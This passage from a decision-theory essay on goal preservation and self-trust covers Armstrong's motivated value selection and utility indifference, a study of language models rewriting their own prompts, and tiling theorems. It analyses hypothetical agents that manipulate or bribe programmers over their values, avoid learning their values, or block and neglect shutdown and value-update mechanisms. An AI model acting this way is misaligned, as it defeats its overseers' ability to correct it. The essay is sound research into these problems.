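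An agent of this kind may still try to control what it learns. Suppose the agent in Armstrong's example can predict that its programmers will say "cake", but its probabilities stay at 50–50 unless it asks. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up as much as 1.5 to have someone say "cake". Armstrong calls this *motivated value selection*. He suggests that a capable agent could ask people leading questions, question them when they were tired, or bribe them. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) classifies the problem as an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition.

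The agent can exploit its predictions because it hasn't yet learned from them. Armstrong's first remedy, *conservation of expected ethics*, resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle. It requires that no act change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. An agent that knew its programmers would say "cake" would then already believe that cakes were right, so it would gain nothing by staying silent.

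Armstrong shows that an agent can satisfy conservation of expected ethics and still prefer not to learn about its values. Suppose the agent can make cakes or deaths, three of whichever is easy or one of whichever is hard. It does not yet know which is easy, but will find out before it acts. Without further information about values, it will choose the easy option, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose that a reliable source would tell it that the hard option is the right one. The agent would then produce only one cake or one death, worth 1, so it avoids the source. Yet the message would leave the probability that cakes are right at 0.5, because cakes are as likely as deaths to be the hard option.

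He therefore requires the equality to hold given any fact the agent might learn:

E[P(u is correct | f, a)] = P(u is correct | f)

for every utility function u, act a and fact f. Given that deaths are easy, an agent that satisfies this condition must already believe that cakes are right if that is what the source's message would imply. Avoiding the source would then gain it nothing. Armstrong did not know how to build such an agent, and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful.

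### Making an agent indifferent to the change

His alternative is to let the agent's utility function change and compensate the agent for the change. He first developed the idea for off switches, where the aim was an agent that valued being shut down as much as carrying on.

Suppose an agent has utility function u and its programmers send a signal to replace it with v. The signal passes through a random process that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. When the switch happens, the agent's utility function becomes

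v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. If the agent expects 10 by v after switching and would have expected 6 by u otherwise, its new function is v − 10 + 6, which has an expected value of 6. If it manipulated its programmers into giving it an easier goal with an expected value of 50, the formula would subtract 50 instead of 10, and the expected value would again be 6. Armstrong proves that the agent pursues u before the switch and v afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking the switch or bringing it about.

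Compensation also makes the agent plan badly for the change. Suppose it can gain 5 units of u today or 8 next week, and knows that its utility function will probably switch from u to v tomorrow. Its compensation depends on how much u it would have achieved if the signal had been blocked, so it waits for the 8. If the switch then happens, it will stop caring about u and collect neither. It acts like a naive chooser, even though it predicts the switch correctly. It would also sacrifice anything it will later need for v to make a tiny gain in u. Armstrong adds that the agent might neglect the equipment that updates its values, or build other agents that lack it.

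The indifferent agent has foresight, and its rule is non-reflective because it gives v no weight before the switch. Yet the agent does not protect u. Whether a non-reflective agent with foresight protects its goals therefore depends on what its present utility function rewards.

### Whether dropping a goal is irrational

These models describe agents that maximise a particular sum, but Omohundro meant his claim to cover any sufficiently intelligent system. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality about means does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality*, taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for reasons. An agent violates means-rationality if it has a goal and fails to take a required means to it. When an agent drops a goal and then stops pursuing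 it, it no longer has that goal, so it never neglects the means to a goal it has.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* describes Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic restated her goal as minimising the number of times she turns down cake. The critic argued that on Monday she should keep the goal, because she would then turn down cake zero times instead of once. Southan replied that Ronya has no failures either way, because the goal she fails to meet on Tuesday is no longer hers.

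Another critic adapted Southan and his co-authors' example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The work takes two days, and she will lose the goal after the first unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue and pressing the button is necessary for that. Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this kind of objection. They hold that means-rationality lets people set themselves up to fail at a goal, as long as they will no longer have that goal when they fail.

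Whether this is plausible depends on the goal. Some desires are conditional on lasting, such as Parfit's wish to swim when the moon rises, and dropping such a desire does not frustrate it. Ronya's goal may well be like this. But if Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares about it, leaving it white frustrates the goal she has when she decides. The utility functions in Everitt and colleagues' model are unconditional in this way, because they also score the steps that follow a rewrite. The timing argument therefore does not undermine Theorem 16, but it does show that whether an agent preserves its goals depends on what those goals are about, as well as on whether the agent is rational.

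A third criticism was that an agent that ignores its present goal when judging the future must really be a hedonistic agent. Southan denied this, since the claim is only that giving up the old goal would not dissatisfy the agent, not that a new goal would satisfy it better.

Southan's argument is hard to turn into a rule for choosing. Suppose the chess player counts scores by its original function, but only while it has that function. Keeping the goal is then worth 6 and rewriting it 0.6, so it keeps the goal. If it instead counts only how far each step falls short of 1, keeping the goal gives a total shortfall of 4 and rewriting it 0.4, so it rewrites the goal. An agent that counts only shortfalls is indifferent in a case like Ronya's, where it expects none either way. Southan can reply that the argument concerns what rationality permits, not what an agent would do.

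Southan also accepts that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons. One commenter argued that developers will probably build systems that care about their goals the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, since people care about their goals this way and current AIs seem to a little as well. Southan found this plausible but said it depends on what kinds of AI people build.

### Language models that revise their own instructions

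AI systems already make lasting changes to their own prompts, memories and tools, as Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) tested what language models do when they can rewrite their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation.

Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. Runs could last up to 20 rounds, though Stroganov extended one to 101. One set of instructions gave the model no goal, a second asked it to make itself happier, and a third asked it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. Six models did three runs with each set, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations.

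Stroganov also checked whether the changes made under the instruction to improve were real improvements. The same model compared answers produced under an old prompt with answers produced under its replacement, without labels showing which was which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Drafts it rejected | New prompt better / worse / no clear difference |
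|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 71.6% | 7 / 1 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 68.2% | 4 / 3 / 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 18.1% | 4 / 4 / 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 15.8% | 3 / 8 / 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 43.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 3.6% | 0 / 0 / 20 |

Models stopped most often when they had no assigned goal (15 of 18 runs), less often when the goal was to be happier (9 of 18), and least often when it was to improve (7 of 18). Stroganov extended one run, in which GPT-4o was still making changes after 101 rounds.

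The values the models wrote into their prompts were fairly stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, usually from the first version onwards, and no model adopted a value that favoured deception or seeking power. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped vocabulary it had used earlier for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 run cut its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

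This is only weak evidence of goal preservation. The experiment changed the models' instructions, not the trained models themselves. The same model wrote every version in a run, so similar values could recur without any attempt to protect them. Stroganov's own check supports this explanation. When he asked five of the models about their values directly, each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's. He also measured the prompts' content rather than the models' behavior. He ran each combination of model and instructions only three times, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier.

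The instruction to become happier comes closest to the hedonistic agent's choice, because it let the models change themselves to be more satisfied. GPT-5.1 gave itself permission to stop judging its own performance, and in 8 of the 18 happiness runs the final prompt no longer described a user to help. But the models were following an instruction, and none of them tried to make itself happier when it had no assigned goal.

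In 2026, developers and outside testers also reported that models in training occasionally reasoned about how their answers would shape what they became. This is closer to what Omohundro had in mind, since training changes the model itself and not only its instructions.

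## Trusting a later self whose choices cannot be predicted

The realistic agent in the previous section could safely leave its utility function alone because it knew what every rewrite would lead to. Most agents know much less about their later selves. Someone who will have to handle a crisis next year can't work out today what they will decide, since that would mean doing next year's thinking now. They may still have to choose between leaving the decision to their later self and restricting that self's options in advance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) is about finding conditions under which an agent would not restrict its later self.

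### Trust and tiling

Demski and his co-authors treat an agent as a series of *agent-moments*, each of which makes one decision. One agent-moment *trusts* another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can belong to different agents, so the definition also covers people deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and an AI system that could interfere with people who want to shut it down.

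Whether one agent-moment trusts another depends on which modifications are available. The potential addict would pay a clinic to cut off the supply, and so does not trust the self who will have tried the drug. But if the only available modification made the craving stronger, the potential addict would turn it down and so count as trusting that self.

A set of properties *tiles* if earlier agent-moments trust later ones with modifications that could remove those properties. The name comes from tiles that repeat across a surface. A single property rarely tiles alone. For example, an honest agent that reasons badly might persuade itself to stop being honest, so an argument that honesty will last must also show that good reasoning will last. For this reason, Demski and colleagues usually ask whether a whole design tiles.

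The idea goes back to a 2013 draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They also formulated the *Vingean principle* that a theory of trust must allow for agents that can't predict what their successors will do. Programmers can't predict the moves of a chess program that plays better than they do, but they can expect it to win because they know how it chooses. Sophisticated choice doesn't satisfy this principle because it uses backward induction, which starts by working out what the later self will do.

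### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that reason in a formal theory T and take an action only if T proves that the action will achieve their goal. Suppose such an agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule. It argues as follows.

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves the goal.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
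3. So any action the successor takes will achieve the goal, and the successor is safe to build.

To use this argument, the agent has to prove the second step within T. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, prevents this. Under the theorem, T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only when T can already prove X. For example, suppose X is the claim that 0 = 1. Since 0 does not equal 1, "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel had already shown that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

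The agent could therefore rely on the second step only for actions that T can already prove will achieve the goal. It would have to check the successor's possible actions one by one in advance, which is what the Vingean principle was meant to avoid. It could instead build a successor with a weaker theory, if T could prove that theory sound. But that successor could approve only a successor with a still weaker theory, so each generation could prove less than the last.

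A reader commenting on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a less technical guide by Nate Soares, suggests that the agent need only check that the successor won't act without a proof in T. That would avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but as the reader acknowledges, it would also stop later generations from improving their logic. The agent would also have shown only that its successor follows the rule, not that following it achieves the goal.

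Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities. An agent that maximises expected utility only needs to expect its successor to do at least as well as a modified one would, rather than prove that it will succeed. Armstrong did not prove a tiling result, and Demski and colleagues set out to prove some.

### Paying because of a coin flip that went the other way

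Their theorems concern *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Its standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, who can predict people perfectly, flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks you for $10. On tails, Omega gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise.

Before the flip, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45 dollars on average, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. Once you have seen heads, paying is worth −10 dollars and refusing is worth 0. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, you should then refuse. Under updateless decision theory, you should pay, because actions are scored by the probabilities you had before you saw anything. Roughly, this means doing what you would have wanted to commit to if you had considered the situation in advance.

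The resolute chooser also acts on an earlier assessment, but only after making a plan. An updateless agent needs no plan, so it pays even if it first hears of Omega after the coin has landed. It would also carry out a costly threat if being disposed to do so would have deterred an attack. If enemies can predict this, an updateless leader can deter them without first acquiring a desire to retaliate, which the leader in MacIntosh's example had to do.

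Under updateless decision theory, an agent defers to its earlier standpoint only on beliefs. It wants money as much as it did before. But when it scores its options, it still gives tails a weight of one half, even though it knows that the coin landed heads. Demski and colleagues compare this to maximising total welfare across one's possible selves. Pettigrew's formula adds up the selves that exist at different times within one history, whereas an updateless agent also counts selves in histories that it knows did not happen.

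Giving the same authority to past values would mean choosing by the past self's scores in the job example, 8 for staying and 1 for taking the job. This is harder to defend. An updateless agent can justify paying Omega with a utility function it still has, since agents who would pay get $45 on average. (Critics reply that this average doesn't help someone who already knows that the coin landed heads.) The past and present selves in the job example share no such utility function, since they disagree about what counts as doing well.

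In both cases, however, the agent follows a standpoint it has left, which may have been a poor one. Demski's 2026 essay *Coherent Care* counts it as a drawback that the theory needs a *prior*, a set of starting probabilities, and that it is unclear what this should be for a real agent, including whether it should already contain the truths of mathematics. The problem is worse for agents that need time to think, because their first beliefs may be almost arbitrary. One proposed remedy is to let agents revise their priors. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* explains that they could do so when they become aware of new possibilities, or after reflecting on how to choose a prior.

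But an updateless agent sometimes uses evidence. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start, and Omega first shows the agent some practice flips. If Omega bases the $100 on what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten heads in ten practice flips, the probability of another is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. But if Omega bases the payout on how likely the agent was to pay across all the practice flips it might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which flips it sees. Demski and colleagues hope that agents with limited computing power can treat the results of further thinking similarly, using them unless there is a good reason not to.

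### Two versions of the rule

A *policy* specifies an action for every observation the agent might make. Dai's first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, picks one action at a time. After observation o, it chooses the action a that maximises

E(u | π\*(o) = a)

Here u is utility, π\* is the agent's own policy, and E is the average by the agent's prior. UDT 1.1 picks the whole policy at once, choosing the π that maximises

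E(u | π\* = π)

The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button. Someone then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is its second turn, and has it press again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. An agent that follows UDT 1.1 compares the four policies and chooses to press green both times.

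Under UDT 1.0, the agent considers each press separately. If it has a credence of 0.8 that it will press red on the other turn, and treats the two presses as independent, red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red on both turns and gets $5. Such an agent would also have a reason to modify itself, because it would get $10 if it could press green on its first turn and fix its second press as green.

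### The first two theorems

Every tiling theorem needs a *fairness* assumption, because otherwise an environment could reward agents for rewriting themselves. Demski and colleagues pair each self-modifying action with one that looks identical from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot might only pretend to use a soldering iron on its circuits. Their first fairness assumption is that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behavior it produces.

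Under this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification (Theorem 1). This is because, for any such policy, another policy produces the same behavior without modification, and by fairness the two are equally good.

This proof has little to do with trust. The agent settles every action in a single calculation, so it never has to rely on a later self whose decision is still open. Demski and colleagues add that nobody could build a powerful agent this way, because real agents have to do new thinking in new situations.

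Theorem 2 gives a similar result for UDT 1.0, which leaves later decisions open. Besides fairness, the theorem assumes that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent will judge each of that policy's actions at least as good as its own action in the same situation. This rules out the trap in the button game, where pressing green twice is the better policy but an agent that expects to press red judges each green press worse. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this theorem too, because the agent trusts itself only as a result of the unjustified assumption that it considers its own decisions good.

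### An agent that reasons about its own procedure

Theorem 3 comes closer to meeting the Vingean principle. It again shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, but this time the agent reasons about how its later self will choose. The theorem makes five assumptions, and the second column shows what each one means if the agent can fix its second press in the button game.

| Assumption | In the button game |
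|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite fixes the second press and nothing else, and can't trigger further rewrites |
| Fine-grained fairness | Pressing green and fixing the second press as green is worth the same as pressing green when the second press will be green anyway |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will use UDT 1.0 on its second turn, but need not know which button it will press |
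| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the second press UDT 1.0 favours, taken by itself, is the one in the best pair of presses |
| Faith in joint argmax | Supposing that its second press will be "whichever belongs to the best pair", the agent expects at least the value of the best pair if it chooses its first press well |

The proof then runs as follows.

1. By fairness, a rewrite is worth no more than some ordinary pair of presses.
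2. No pair is worth more than the best one, which is worth $10.
3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent can expect at least $10 if it chooses its first press well and its second press is whichever belongs to the best pair.
4. By action coordination, that second press is also the one that UDT 1.0 favours by itself.
5. By knowledge of its procedure, the agent will make that press without a rewrite.
6. So leaving the second press open is worth at least as much as fixing it.

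The agent with a credence of 0.8 in red violates action coordination, which is why it would rather rewrite itself. Theorem 4, a variation on the same proof, uses the simpler assumption that learning how the agent will act on one occasion never changes which action is best on another. No agent could satisfy this assumption in the button game, because anyone who learned that the other press was red should press red. Theorem 3 allows the two presses to depend on each other, as long as the agent expects to coordinate well.

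Faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose a player has found a move worth 8 and expects further thought to produce one worth only 7, when it would in fact produce one worth 9. The player would commit to the move worth 8 if they could, instead of trusting their later self. The theorem excludes players like this. Demski and colleagues concede that this comes close to violating the Vingean principle, because the agent needn't predict its later choice but must estimate the value of that choice as well as if it could predict it.

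They describe their results as mathematical sketches and admit other weaknesses. In their model, every modification works with certainty, and in Theorem 3 a modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. They expect that others can relax this second limit considerably, but not remove it. An agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it has only ever seen some of the consequences. The proof also requires the agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which is hard to do without contradiction.

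### Weakening the assumptions

Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026) reports that his later paper, *Communication & Trust*, no longer treats self-modifying actions as a special class. Instead, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its reasoning. This is more like human life, where changing oneself is rarely a separate choice.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes the assumption of faith in joint argmax. If the agent may underestimate the best pair by up to ε, it can prefer a self-modifying action by at most ε, because the other steps in the proof don't magnify the error. In the chess example, the player undervalues further thought by 2, so committing to a move can look better by at most 2, and in this case it looks better by 1.

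The manuscript then considers an agent that faces the same kind of choice repeatedly and learns from its rewards. Its errors in estimating values, coordinating with itself and predicting its own procedure add up, but under the manuscript's conditions the average error per round tends to zero. This guarantee covers only the long-run average, so it allows occasional harmful choices, and a single irreversible rewrite could be enough to do the damage. For example, an agent that preferred a harmful rewrite only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would satisfy the guarantee, since it would have done so only 100 times by round 10,000.

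The main version of the result also assumes that what the agent does in one situation is no evidence of what it will do in another. In the manuscript's counterexample, the agent has two options now and two later.

| | Good later action | Bad later action |
|---|---|---|
| First option now | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Second option now | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The first option is better by 0.1 whatever the agent does later. But if the agent expects to follow the first option with the bad later action and the second with the good one, it will score the first at 0.2 and the second at 0.8. The conflict is the same as in Newcomb's problem.

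The manuscript gives two ways to do without this assumption. The first limits the guarantee to situations where the agent's actual choice is at least as good as the alternatives whatever happens later, although the best policy overall may lie outside these situations. In the second, the agent commits itself to trying every combination of actions again and again, though less and less often. It can then learn what each combination is worth without making any irreversible changes, because by fairness it learns the same thing from acting as a modified self would. This requires many repetitions, and a person deciding whether to become a parent can't try both options hundreds of times.

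Demski has since turned to a different model. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, he has given lower priority to perfecting decision theory. He now studies two *logical inductors*, reasoners with limited computing power that revise their beliefs as they think. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, and he wants to find out when one should trust the other. These inductors do update on what they learn.

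### Later selves with different values

All four theorems in *Understanding Trust* keep the utility function u fixed. A modification changes what the agent will do, and the agent scores the result by u. An agent with knowledge of decision procedure knows that its later self will also maximise u, using the same prior. The theorems therefore give conditions under which an agent would leave its later choices alone, as Everitt's theorems did for agents that can predict the effects of every rewrite. They don't show when an agent could endorse values that differ from its own.

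The proof fails if values change. In the version of the job example where the person can go back after a year, going back scores 8 and keeping the job scores 4 by present values, but by the later self's values going back scores 5 and keeping the job scores 9. The person would prefer to bind the later self, and so does not trust it, however well they can predict its choice.

Trust doesn't require shared values, however. People leave decisions to an accountant who cares only about the fee, as long as earning the fee requires doing the accounts well. Someone can also endorse a value without trusting the later self who will hold it. A prospective parent may be glad that they will come to love their child, but still put the child's education fund beyond their own reach because they expect they would otherwise spend it on toys.

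A theorem that judged later choices only by present values would need to assume that the new values were close enough to the old ones. Suppose the later self has the same beliefs, and that for every option its score v differs from the present score u by at most δ. If the later self chooses b and the present self would have chosen a, then

u(b) ≥ v(b) − δ ≥ v(a) − δ ≥ u(a) − 2δ

The later self's choice loses at most 2δ by present values, so the present self should leave the later one alone if binding it would lose more than that. This limit doesn't require a common scale for u and v. Rescaling v doesn't change what the later self chooses, so we can use whichever scale brings v closest to u. In the job example, we can rescale the later self's scores so that both options score almost 6, with keeping the job slightly ahead. Then δ is about 2 and the limit is about 4, which is what the person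 would lose. However, this trust is non-reflective.

The existing theorems would also apply if all the selves chose by Pettigrew's average with fixed weights, because they would then share a function W that could replace u. The selves could then trust each other even though their own utilities differed, but the proof assumes that they already agree on the weights and would fail if the weights shifted.

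Fairness would also need attention, since it requires that for any change to the agent, some other action leads to the same behavior and utility without the change. That condition fails for Jeffrey's smoker and for anyone else who cares about what they will value as well as what they will do. A theorem about endorsement therefore couldn't assume that values matter only for the behavior they produce.

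*Coherent Care* suggests that selves who don't share a utility function might still share a purpose. Demski views an agent as a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, whose parts should not work against each other. One way to make this precise is to rule out any policy if another would be better by the preferences of at least one decision-point and worse by none. The sophisticated chooser who never tries the drug fails this test, since both selves would rather try it and stop than never try it. But the test doesn't settle whether to stop or carry on, because each self prefers a different option.

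Demski also suggests that the selves are morally uncertain about the same thing, which determines what is worth caring about. Their utilities would then differ because their beliefs about it differed. On this view, an agent could even refuse to pay Omega if it cared only about what happens in the real world and so treated how the coin landed as relevant to what matters. Demski says that the picture is not fully worked out.

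A theorem built on it would have to assume something like van Fraassen's reflection principle for beliefs about what matters, so that the earlier self expected the later one to be better informed. It would also have to replace faith in joint argmax with confidence that the later self's thinking would improve its values, even though the earlier self couldn't predict those values. That might be reasonable for Callard's music student, but not for someone about to take a drug that changes tastes at random.
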